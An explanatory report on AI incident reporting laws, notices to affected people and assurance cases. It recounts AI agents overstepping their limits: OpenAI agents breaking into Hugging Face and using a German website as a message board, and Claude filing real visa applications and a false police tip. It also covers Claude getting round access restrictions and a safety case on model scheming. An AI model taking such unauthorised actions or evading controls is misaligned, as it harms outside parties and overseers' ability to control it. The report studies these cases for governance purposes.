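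The crash order has the clearest trigger. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, it applies if the automated system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash and the crash had an outcome such as a death, a trip to hospital or an airbag deployment. A crash therefore still counts if the system handed control back to the driver just before impact. Nobody has to decide whether the system caused the crash before reporting it.

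A serious incident under the EU's AI Act is harder to identify. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

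The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says that many of these terms are vague or undefined. Draft guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive, lists misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples of an incident or malfunction, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. But these become serious incidents only if they lead to one of the listed harms. If a sepsis model fails to flag a patient who then dies, someone has to judge whether an alert would have helped.

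### The EU's postponement

Article 73 is one of the law's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or built into regulated products. Article 72 requires providers to monitor these systems after release. The EU originally planned to apply most of the high-risk rules from August 2026, but its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them.

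The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded as safety components in regulated products. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains the delay as a way to ensure that the necessary standards and support are ready.

The postponement appears to cover Articles 72 and 73 too. Both apply only to high-risk systems, so they would have little effect before the high-risk rules start. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* also records a grace period for these duties. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), stand-alone systems on the market before December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them after that date, although systems intended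 for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment tool released in November 2027 and never substantially changed might therefore never come under Article 73.

The postponement does not cover Article 55. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the EU, has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents were responsible and had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal test. Under the federal guidance, this would clearly be a control incident. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required the report.

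Fischer and Presta write that the law arguably does not cover the incident because it caused no deaths, serious harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

The other doubt is whether Article 55 covers unreleased models. It applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. By contrast, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

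OpenAI's decision to report did not settle the question, which soon arose again. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had filed no formal report. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security weaknesses. Euractiv also wrote that OpenAI had not reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. The Next Web says OpenAI did file a report on that incident, perhaps later.

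The AI Office can demand information even when a company's duty to report is unclear. Constantin reports that the Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their incidents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked them how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and how their safety practices had changed. But a regulator must suspect an incident before it can ask useful questions, and a reporting duty is supposed to alert it.

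### US states and the White House

The state laws would probably not have required a report either. California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories of critical safety incident, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to catastrophes with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if both of these conditions also hold:

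- the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it;
- it demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face incident may meet some of these requirements but doubt it meets them all. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks but had not invited an attack on a real company, so the condition about tests is arguably met. It is less clear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or just used every available means to finish the task. The increase in catastrophic risk is hardest to show. Fischer and Presta similarly conclude that no known escape by an AI agent has clearly met the state definition.

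The requirement for the fourth category is circular. An investigator usually needs details of an incident to decide whether a model was deceptive or whether the risk of catastrophe has increased, but a company must provide those details only if one of these is true. A trigger based on observable facts, as in the crash order, would avoid this. A state could require a report whenever an agent gains access to an outside system without permission, and decide later whether the model was deceptive.

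No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such events. In October 2026, after Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force demanded that developers report incidents immediately and promptly repair any damage, according to Hoefer. At its first formal meeting soon afterwards, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for companies to notify the government. The federal guidance, which appeared the next day, recommends notifying the government and sharing information publicly, but it is voluntary. Until the reporting process exists, a company that wants to comply with the demand has to decide what "immediately" means and which events to report.

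### Why counts of incidents are not rates

Public databases collect incidents that laws do not cover. The AI Incident Database relies largely on news articles and other published accounts that people submit. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches the news automatically. A hospital about to introduce a chatbot can use both to look up how other chatbots have failed and test for the same faults.

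Incident databases rely on news reports, so their totals are hard to interpret. Journalists write about a chatbot that insults a celebrity, but they rarely hear about a courier who loses work because of a chatbot's mistake. If the number of recorded incidents doubles in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or journalists may have become more interested in it.

For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report certain malfunctions, as well as deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, and it publishes these reports. Mandatory reporting depends less on news coverage, but someone still has to suspect the device. When a sepsis model misses a patient, the nurse sees no alert, just as for hundreds of other patients. The University of Michigan researchers had to check thousands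 of hospital records to learn how often Epic's model missed sepsis. Reports about individual patients would probably not have revealed this.

Even complete reports give only a count, and a rate also requires a denominator, such as the number of patients, conversations or miles. Suppose two chatbots have these records for a year:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 120 | 30 |
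| Conversations | 600 million | 50 million |
| Reported incidents per million conversations | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Share of incidents that anyone reports | 10% | 50% |
| Actual incidents per million conversations | 2.0 | 1.2 |

A has four times as many reports as B, but B has three times as many reports per conversation. A's actual incident rate is higher than B's, because most of A's incidents go unreported. In practice, nobody outside the companies knows the number of conversations, and often nobody knows what share of incidents is reported. A developer that encourages reports may also look worse than one that hides its complaint form.

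The crash data have similar problems, even though the trigger for reporting is clear. A crash report does not include the total distance driven by all vehicles with the same system. NHTSA also says that companies have sometimes classified driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa. When a company submits several reports of the same crash, NHTSA uses the latest version. Manufacturers and operators both have reporting duties, so anyone counting crashes has to check whether two companies have reported the same one.

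A regulator could calculate incident rates by asking developers to report total use along with incidents. It could also estimate under-reporting by searching a random sample of conversations or patient records for incidents and checking how many were reported.

### Flaws that outsiders find

An outsider can sometimes report a flaw before it causes an incident. In computer security, a researcher who discovers a weakness commonly tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the problem, and then publishes the finding. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists 2025 work by Longpre and colleagues among existing studies of incident databases and practical matters such as documentation.

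The same practice needs some changes for models. A researcher who reports that a chatbot reveals private data should include the exact model version, the settings and the share of attempts that succeeded, because the developer may try the prompt once and see nothing wrong. The flaw may also affect several companies' models. If the same wording defeats the safeguards of five models, telling one developer leaves the other four exposed, so a shared reporting channel would help developers and the many deployers who build products on their models.

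Researchers also need to know that a company will not sue them or close their accounts for testing its product in good faith. The company could promise this to researchers who follow stated rules, such as using only their own data and stopping as soon as they have shown the flaw. Without such a promise, some researchers will keep their findings to themselves or publish them without warning the company.

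The RubyGems and German website cases show why companies should want such reports. Outside researchers revealed both, and The Next Web writes that none of the monitoring in place had caught the German website case. But outsiders can examine only systems they have access to, and they could not have tested the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face incident. Their reports therefore cannot replace a duty to report events inside a company.

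### Candour and legal exposure

A useful incident report explains what failed, when staff discovered it and what they already knew. Hoefer observes that the same information would help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor prove that the company was at fault. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, fines for breaking the AI Act's reporting rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and affected users may also sue. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to report as little as the law allows.

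act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that, under the Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This gives companies limited reassurance, because a court could still draw its own conclusions from the facts in the report. Arnold and Llerena also point out that under a voluntary system, the companies that disclose the most face the most scrutiny. Some state laws make this worse by requiring little more than a date and a short summary, so a less open company can disclose almost nothing.

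In the United States, pilots and other aviation workers can report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes, which other authorities investigate. Pilots therefore have a personal reason to report mistakes that nobody else may have noticed.

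The anonymity and immunity that pilots get for reporting incidents would be harder to extend to AI developers. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so a report without a name is fairly anonymous. Only a handful of companies train the most powerful models, and a description of the model or product may be enough to identify the company. A company also has more to gain from immunity than a pilot does, since it could report a serious failure mainly to escape a lawsuit. Protection should therefore cover near misses and prevent reports from being used as evidence, but leave victims free to sue over harm they can prove in other ways.

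GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommended in 2026 that reporting rules cover near misses and encourage candid, early reports, according to Hoefer. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could first send a simple notice, then a full report once it has dealt with the incident. They suggest it could report less urgent events periodically, in anonymous totals. A full investigation can take weeks. OpenAI apologised for waiting until it had finished one before telling the Australian government that an agent had breached a public health statistics portal, and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

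There are good reasons to publish some reports. After the Hugging Face incident, outside experts analysed the available facts and asked how secure the test had been and how quickly OpenAI had noticed the escape. Other companies could check their own defences. Publication also lets outsiders challenge an incomplete account that omits something embarrassing and that an overworked government office might accept.

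Confidential reports can include details that would be unsafe to publish. A detailed account of how an agent got round a security measure could help criminals do the same, and transcripts may contain customers' private data. Engineers are also more likely to describe a near miss frankly if they don't expect the press to report it. For an event that harmed outsiders, the strongest case is for promptly publishing the basic facts and reporting the technical details confidentially. For near misses, confidential reports and published totals may be enough.

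Confidential reports must reach people who can act on them. Arnold and Llerena warn that some state laws restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of their internal use of AI, even though federal agencies have more national security expertise. A state office could receive the first warning of a dangerous fault in an unreleased model but lack the staff to assess it and permission to pass it on.

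## What are affected people told, and does it help them?

When a chatbot wrongly refuses a customer a refund, a report to a regulator does not inform the customer. The company can tell the customer that it uses AI, what the AI is known to get wrong, that the system has changed, or that the system failed in a way that affected them.

### Four kinds of disclosure

Suppose a tax-software company adds a chatbot that answers customers' questions about what income they must declare.

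| The company discloses | Example | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | "You are chatting with an AI assistant" | Ask for a person instead |
| Known limits | "In our tests, 40% of its answers about foreign income were wrong" | Check those answers elsewhere |
| A change | "We replaced the model on 3 March" | Check answers more carefully until the new version has proved itself |
| A failure | "On 10 February we wrongly told you that rent from your flat in Spain was not taxable" | Correct the tax return |

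People who are refused a loan or a job may not think to question a computer's part in the decision unless they know it had one. Knowing that a chatbot is an AI is less useful, because it doesn't help anyone judge a particular answer.

A statement of limits helps only if it is specific. Suppose the company tests the chatbot on 900 questions about pensions and 100 about foreign income. It gets all the pension questions right but only 60 of the foreign income questions, so the company can truthfully advertise 96% accuracy. A customer with a flat in Spain who relies on that figure will trust the chatbot's answer about rent from the flat far too much.

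People also learn a system's limits by using it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Suppose a bookkeeper has noticed the pattern and checks every answer about foreign income, but none about pensions. The company then releases a better model:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about pensions (900 questions) | 0 | 18 |
| Wrong answers about foreign income (100 questions) | 40 | 10 |
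| All wrong answers | 40 | 28 |
| Wrong answers the bookkeeper misses | 0 | 18 |

The new model makes fewer mistakes, but more of them end up in tax returns. Yan and colleagues measured these errors, called negative flips, in which a new model gets wrong what the old one got right. If the company announced the change, the bookkeeper could go back to checking some pension answers for a while.

Companies don't always announce changes to their models. OpenAI, for example, released its flattering version of GPT-4o without an announcement. In June 2026 Anthropic was criticized for quietly downgrading certain requests made to its most capable model. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company then promised to tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns. Without that notice, users may conclude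 that even the best model cannot answer their question, when they could take it elsewhere.

A failure notice differs from the other three because it concerns something that has already happened to a particular person. A public postmortem cannot replace it. Anthropic's account of its 2025 routing fault gave the share of Claude Code users affected, but a programmer could not tell from that figure whether to recheck the code Claude wrote for them that month.

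### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots and other AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The main exception is for cases where this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 50 AI Act*). Systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime are also exempt, unless the public can use them to report an offence.

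The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains that deployers must tell people when software is recognising their emotions or categorising them by their physical features. Deployers must also label deepfakes, and AI-generated text on matters of public interest that has had no human review or editorial control. The law firm Cooley notes that systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output.

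The Commission has also issued non-binding guidelines, and there is a voluntary code of practice. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the law.

Article 50 mostly covers the first kind of disclosure. The tax company could comply by labelling its chatbot, even if every answer about foreign income were wrong. If a shop's chatbot blamed a courier for a missing parcel, the courier would not see the chatbot's label, because he never talks to it.

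Later rules go further for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit. Article 26 will require deployers to tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them, and employers to tell workers before using one in the workplace. Providers will have to tell deployers how accurate a system is and what might make it fail, though deployers need not pass this on to the people affected. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems.

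Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a decision if it is based on a high-risk system's output, has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and in their view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights (RGPD, *Article 86*). The deployer must explain the system's role and the decision's "main elements". The article is in a different part of the Act but depends on the same high-risk category, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

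Europeans already have some of these rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. If a decision with serious effects is fully automated, the person can usually have a human reconsider it. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, describes a long disagreement over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. It cites an adviser to the EU's highest court, who thought the right covered both the method and the reasons for a particular result. In 2025 the court confirmed that people can demand an explanation and held that handing over a formula is not enough. The case involved a customer who was refused a mobile-phone contract after an automated credit check.

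The GDPR's right to human review covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender may avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. Article 86 of the EU AI Act has no such condition, so it will apply to decisions a person makes based on the system's output.

BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An explanation can do this when the person can see the error in it. Someone refused a loan because of "two missed payments" will know if they never missed any. But suppose the lender's model gave too much weight to short employment histories for a week after a faulty update. The explanation would accurately describe how the bad decision was made, and the applicant would have to suspect a fault before they could challenge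 it. Only the lender could see that the same thing had happened to 500 other applicants.

### What American law requires

The United States has no broad legal requirement for developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). A company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public unless a narrower rule applies. For example, a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that mislead consumers about safety, including by concealing known weaknesses.

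States and cities have passed narrower disclosure laws, including these:

| Law | Who must be told | What they must be told | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Job candidates | The employer will use an automated hiring tool, at least 10 business days beforehand | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | Job applicants and employees | The employer uses AI in decisions such as hiring or dismissal | In force since January 2026 |
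| California, AB 3030 | Patients | Generative AI wrote a clinical message, and how to reach a human | In force since January 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Users of companion chatbots | The chatbot is an AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise | In force since January 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | The public | How large developers assess catastrophic risks | In force since January 2026 |

The California rule for patients is the most practical of these, because the notice must include a way to reach a human. The rule does not apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.

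New York City's law also requires employers to publish the results of a yearly bias audit, which compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. But the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer initially decides whether its own tool does so. A candidate who sees no notice cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is breaking the law. The city cannot tell from employers' websites either, so it has to ask employers what software they use and how.

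None of the laws in the table would require the tax company to tell a customer that a particular answer was wrong. Most of them apply before or during an interaction, when the company does not yet know which answers will be wrong.

### Anthropic's October 2026 disclosures

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published an account of things its models had done on other organisations' websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories. Claude had:

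- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have;
- worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee;
- used link-shortening services to get round limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Two of the cases became widely known. In one, a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. According to Hoefer, the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, and *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that it sent one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said nobody had hacked or compromised its systems.

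In the other case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model filled in the tip form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, adding that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description.

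Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the homicide investigators.

| | Visa applications | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Occurred | May and August | 18 July |
| Detected | Late September | 28 September |
| Recipient told | 8 October | 7 October |
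| Public told | 9 October | 9 October |

Hoefer writes that the Philadelphia case points to at least three different timelines. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and nine more to tell the police, who called the delay unacceptable. If a law had required notice within 72 hours of detection, the police would have been told only six days sooner.

Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal and considers them much less serious than its models' intrusions during cybersecurity tests, which it disclosed earlier in the year. The White House's Super Intelligence Force called the cases "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. The known consequences support Anthropic's description, but the outcome also depended on a spam filter and incomplete forms. If detectives had acted on the tip in July, a notice in October would have come too late to prevent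 the wasted work.

Nobody in the Philadelphia police had asked Claude for anything. The victim's family and anyone living nearby who matched the description might have suffered most, and they had even less connection to the model. If the police had questioned someone who matched, Anthropic would have had no way of knowing. The police would have had to tell that person that the tip came from a machine, and they could do so only after Anthropic had told them.

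The notices let their recipients check what had happened. The police could find the tip and establish that it had gone no further, and the State Department could confirm that it had processed none of the applications. Anthropic notified all the government agencies involved but did not name them publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It was reasonable to tell the agencies more than the public, since the agencies needed details that could have helped an attacker.

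In its statement, the White House demanded "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public", and remediation for the affected organisations and any Americans harmed. Curi and colleagues point out that the White House did not explain what would happen to a company that failed to comply.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also stopped giving models live web access in its internal evaluations. This should prevent further false tips from those tests, but it also makes the tests less like real use, so the company may learn less about how a model behaves on the open web.

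### Data breaches and medical recalls

Other industries already have to tell people about certain failures that affect them. Merken and Scarcella note that all 50 US states require companies to notify individuals when a security breach exposes certain types of personal information, although the details differ by state. Under the GDPR, an organisation must tell people about a breach without undue delay if it is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk. The notice must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the organisation's response, and give a contact.

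Breach laws are triggered by the exposure of data, which is usually fairly clear. A company can often establish which records an intruder reached, and the law lists the types of information that count. If the tax chatbot revealed one customer's income to another, the company might have to notify the first customer. But breach laws would not require it to tell customers that the chatbot had given them wrong advice.

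A medical-device recall is closer to what is needed when an AI system fails, because it concerns a product that does not work properly. In the United States, the manufacturer may correct a recalled device on site, for example by installing new software, instead of taking it back. The manufacturer writes to the hospitals that have the device, identifies the affected models and serial numbers, explains the danger and gives instructions. The hospital then works out which patients are affected. For some implants, the manufacturer must be able to trace the patients itself.

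Suppose a sepsis model ignored the results from one laboratory for two weeks after an update. The developer may not know the patients' names, but it can tell the hospital which version was faulty and when it ran. The hospital can then find the patients whose results came from that laboratory, and doctors can reassess those still in their care. This only works if each organisation passes the notice on, so contracts between developers and deployers should require it. A company that rents a language model needs the same arrangement, because the model's developer usually cannot contact that company's customers.

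Data breach notices and medical device recalls are imperfect models for notices about AI errors. After a breach, people mostly guard against future harm, for instance by changing a password, while a hospital responding to a recall mostly needs to stop using the device or repair it. When an AI system gives wrong answers, the provider may have fixed the fault before anyone hears about it, but people may still be acting on the old answers. The notice has to help them find and undo decisions based on those answers.

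### What a useful failure notice contains

Here is a notice that the tax company could send to the customer with the flat in Spain:

> Between 3 and 17 February, our AI assistant gave wrong answers about rent from property abroad. On 10 February it told you that this rent was not taxable, but it is. If you left the rent out of your tax return, please correct the return by 30 April. Our accountants will do this for you free, and we will pay any penalty caused by our mistake.

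The notice tells the customer what happened and when, that it happened to them, what to recheck, and what the company will do about it. Leaving out any of this would make it much less useful. Without the dates, the customer would not know whether an answer from January was also wrong, and if the notice didn't name the subject affected, they would have to recheck the whole return. If the company had not offered a remedy, some customers could not afford to correct the mistake.

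Many companies might prefer to say, "We recently identified an issue affecting the quality of some responses. This has now been resolved." This may be true, but customers cannot act on it. Someone who relied on a faulty response for their tax return might also take "resolved" to mean that the return is correct.

When a company finds a fault that could cause serious harm, such as a wrong dose of medicine, it should send a short warning at once and the details later, because it often does not know everything at first. It should distinguish people it knows were affected from people who might have been. The corrected answer also needs checking, ideally by a person, since the same system could get it wrong again.

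### Why notices depend on logs

To notify the people affected by an incident, the company has to record the time of each request, the customer's account and a way to reach anyone else affected. These are in addition to the conversations, tool calls and version numbers needed to investigate the incident.

The version record identifies which version of a chatbot a customer used, much as a serial number identifies a device. The date alone may not be enough, because the live service can change between two customers or send them to different servers at the same moment.

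The records a company needs to identify affected users depend on the fault. After a routing fault like Anthropic's in 2025, it could identify them from a list of which server handled each request, without reading their conversations. To find the users who received the wrong tax advice, it would have to search the conversations themselves. The company could therefore keep the technical records for a long time and delete the text sooner, but it would then be unable to trace some faults in the answers.

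Deleting records too soon can make it impossible to notify the people affected. If Anthropic had kept its test records for only 30 days, the record of the false tip would have been gone on 17 August, six weeks before anyone found it. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Six months would have been long enough to trace both the tip and the visa applications, although the rule would not have applied to Anthropic's internal tests.

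Someone also has to review the logs. In a letter from Congress about the intrusions during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Rep. Casar's office asked whether Anthropic or Irregular, a security company, had noticed any unexpected network traffic before 23 July, whether anyone had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. The office complained that Anthropic had not answered when first asked. These are the right questions, because if nobody reviews a log, the company can use it to identify whom to notify only after learning of the fault in some other way.

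Automated review can find more faults, but a company should be careful about sending notices based on it alone. If it sent an error notice for every reply that the model grader in the earlier example flagged, 11 out of 12 notices would be about good answers. Some recipients might then change a correct tax return.

An organisation cannot always identify everyone affected from its logs. A shop can write to the customer who reported a missing parcel, but its chatbot's records may not name the courier who was blamed. To identify the courier, the shop would have to match the order with the delivery company's records. In Philadelphia, by contrast, the address of the web form was enough to identify the police as the recipient.

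### Do people act on notices?

Critics of mandatory disclosure argue that people ignore most notices because they see too many to read, often can't understand them and rarely have time to act on them. Lawmakers like disclosure because it is cheap and hard to oppose, so it may replace rules that would protect people better. Disclosure can also shift responsibility to users. A chatbot that displays "AI can make mistakes, so check important information" leaves the checking to someone who may have asked because they could not work out the answer themselves.

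This is a strong objection to general warnings. Suppose the tax chatbot has given wrong advice to 500 of its 100,000 customers, and each could save £400 by correcting their return. Checking a return takes half an hour. If the company sends a general warning to everyone, each customer has a 0.5% chance of being affected:

expected saving from checking = 0.5% × £400 = £2

Few people would spend half an hour to save £2, so ignoring the warning is sensible for most of them. But if most do, most of the 500 will never correct their returns. If everyone checked, they would spend a total of 50,000 hours to find 500 mistakes.

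If the company notifies only the 500 affected customers, checking is worth £400 to each of them and takes 250 hours in total. Each customer also receives fewer notices. Suppose the company has 50 faults of this size each year, affecting different customers at random. If it warned everyone each time, a customer would receive about 200 warnings for every one that applied to them. With targeted notices, they would receive one about every four years and would have more reason to read it.

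So the objection is weaker against specific, timely notices than against general warnings, but it still applies. The notice may go to an old address. A message that says a tax return is wrong and asks the customer to follow a link looks like fraud, so the company should show the same notice inside the customer's account. Some people will read the notice and still not understand what to do.

A specific notice can also shift responsibility if it leaves 500 people to fix the company's mistake. Where the company can repair the damage itself, it should do so and then tell the customer. A shop whose chatbot wrongly refused refunds can pay them, so customers get their money even if they never open the message. The tax company cannot refile a return without the customer's consent, but it can prepare the correction and ask for approval.

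Companies may worry that admitting failures will make people trust them less, but sometimes people should. A customer who stops relying on the chatbot for questions about foreign income is better off, since 40% of those answers are wrong, but one who gives up on it entirely and guesses the answers to pension questions may be worse off. A study of disclosure should therefore measure whether people make better decisions afterwards, not only whether they say they trust the system more or less.

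Such evidence is scarce for failure notices about AI. Nobody seems to have measured how many people correct a decision after learning that an AI system got it wrong, or how quickly that number falls as the notice is delayed. The police and the State Department had staff who could look up a form in their records, so their experience is weak evidence of what a person with a wrong tax return or a wrong diagnosis would do.

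A company could test how well a notice works while still notifying everyone affected. It could randomly assign the 500 customers to receive either a notice that only explains the mistake or one that also includes a prepared correction, then count how many in each group corrected their returns. If half did so with the first version and 80% with the second, 250 people in each group would be enough to show a clear difference. Sending no notice to a comparison group would be wrong if it would harm those people's finances or health.

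Such an experiment would still cover only customers. Before researchers could learn whether notices help couriers, rejected job applicants or people named in a false police tip, deployers would have to record who these people are.

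## Can evidence from operation justify a claim of reliability?

The logs that help a company notify people can also help it decide whether to keep a system in service. To use them this way, the company needs an argument that connects them to a specific claim. An assurance case sets out this argument and the doubts that could defeat it.

### A small assurance case

Suppose the shop whose agent split large refunds has repaired its payment software and wants to keep the agent running. Its case might look like this:

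| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent gives a customer more than £100 on an order without a manager's approval in fewer than 1 in 10,000 refund requests |
| Context | The repaired agent, with its current model, prompt and tools, answering written requests from the shop's own customers until the end of June |
| Argument | The payment software adds up the refunds on each order and blocks any total above £100, so an overpayment requires both a mistake by the agent and a failure of the check |
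| Evidence | Unit tests of the check; 1,500 simulated requests and 40,000 live ones, with no unapproved overpayment; the investigation of the earlier incidents |
| Doubt | The agent can also issue vouchers, which the check does not count |

Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. If the agent can give away £150 in vouchers, the argument fails even if every refund so far was correct. The shop must either include vouchers in the check or limit the claim to cash.

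According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the main claim should identify the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating conditions, what the system is allowed to do and how much risk is acceptable. Without these details, nobody can tell when the claim no longer applies.

The unit tests support a general claim about the check because its code is readable, but they don't measure how often the agent will attempt an overpayment. The simulated requests can include tricks that customers rarely try, but not in realistic proportions. The live requests do have realistic proportions, and the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 1 in 13,000. That bound assumes that the shop would have noticed a failure. If its log leaves out vouchers, it will show no overpayments however many vouchers the agent gives away. The incident records show how the agent failed before,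 but they don't give a rate, and a month without reports may only mean that nobody looked for failures.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that operational data should be recent, authentic and traceable to particular versions. The data also need enough detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that can either intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when needed. If the log counts errors without recording their type, even an analysis that seems cautious can overstate the software's safety. If the monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, the outcome alone does not show whether the car needed to brake.

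Reviewers can also doubt an assurance case's argument. In a published safety case (an assurance case about safety), Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals, partly because this would require stealth equal to that of the most capable humans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives two counterexamples that involved no stealth: Knight Capital's trading loss and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The tests of the model's stealth may be accurate, but they can't support the conclusion if severe harm does not require stealth.

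### How failure-free use changes an estimate

The rule of three ignores anything the shop knew before it started counting. Bayesian inference includes this knowledge as a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate before any use. A uniform prior treats every rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n representative, independent uses without a failure, the expected failure rate is:

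∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. This result is known as Laplace's rule of succession. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) uses it unless knowledge of the system justifies a different prior. For the shop's 40,000 requests, the rule gives an expected failure rate of about 1 in 40,000.

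The uniform prior makes strong assumptions, though it may sound neutral. It gives the agent a 50% chance of failing more than half the time and only a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting the shop's target. Nobody who believed that would have released the agent. The Jeffreys prior, also a common choice, gives an expected failure rate of 1/(2n + 2) from the same evidence, which is about half as high. The choice of prior has a large effect here because the agent has had no failures, and it would hardly matter if there had been many.

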